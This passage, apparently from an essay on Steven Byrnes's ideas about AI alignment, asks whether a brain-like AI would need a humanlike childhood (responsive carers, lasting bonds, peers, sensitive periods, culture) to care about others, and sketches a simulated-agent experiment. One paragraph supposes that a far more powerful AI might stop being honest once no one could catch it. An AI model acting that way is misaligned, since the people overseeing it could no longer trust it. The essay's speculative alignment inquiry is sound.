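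Responsive care has the best evidence. Babies in St Petersburg gained social skills when staff became more responsive, and foster care in Bucharest probably made some boys less callous. An AI wouldn't need the feeding and warmth that care gives a baby. But care also teaches a baby that her actions have effects, and an AI that learns from approval would likewise need somebody to react to it.

Children also seem to need someone who stays, even if it is only another child. Whether an AI would need this depends on its drives. Byrnes sees no use in giving it the drives behind love, play or loneliness, because he thinks sympathy and approval are enough. An AI that can't be lonely may not suffer when its carers keep changing. But it may also never learn what children learn by loving one particular person, and nobody knows how much of people's ordinary concern for others comes from that experience.

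Isabelle had only her mother for company until she was six and a half, and she later got on normally with other children, so later company can probably make up for a lack of early playmates. Peers might matter more to an AI once it is grown. Byrnes worries that people stay honest partly because others could catch and shame them, and that an AI far more powerful than anyone around it would have nothing to fear. He suspects that pride in being honest can survive without this threat, but only if the drives are set up correctly. If he is wrong, the AI would need company of roughly equal power throughout its life, and a good childhood could not replace it. Other AIs could provide that company, but they might approve of the wrong things.

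Timing is the hardest part of a humanlike childhood to judge. Isolation harms young mice more than adult ones, but some of the damage is reversible, and the orphanage studies can't separate the effects of when deprivation happened from how long it lasted. An AI doesn't go through myelination or puberty unless its builders imitate them. It could still have something like a sensitive period if early learning limited what it learned later, as imprinting does in chicks. For example, an AI that came to trust one group of people might avoid everyone else, so whom it met first could matter even if it never lost the ability to learn.

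Culture is the easiest part of a humanlike childhood to supply, since books and videos contain so much of it. Children take up the language, religion and many of the standards of the people around them, and an AI would have to get these from somewhere too. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that children may also absorb kindness from a culture that takes it for granted, without needing any reward. Byrnes replied that in every culture it has occurred to someone to be unkind. People everywhere know how to lie, and whether they do depends on what they want. If that is right, an AI can learn from books and videos what its neighbours consider fair, but it will care only if its drives make it want to live up to that standard.

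### Testing it on a small scale

Researchers could begin testing these ideas without a brain-like AGI, by giving several hundred small simulated agents a reward for another agent's success and then varying their childhoods. They could vary whether an agent's partner responds to it or ignores it, whether the partner stays the same or is replaced every day, and whether the two meet early or late. Afterwards, each agent would face a stranger it could help, but helping would leave the agent worse off and earn it no reward.

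The closest existing experiments used simulated chicks, and none of the agent designs matched the real birds. So if the simulated children turned out selfish, the cause might be their drives, their upbringing or the way they learned. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several learning algorithms, including some closer to the brain's than any they have now.
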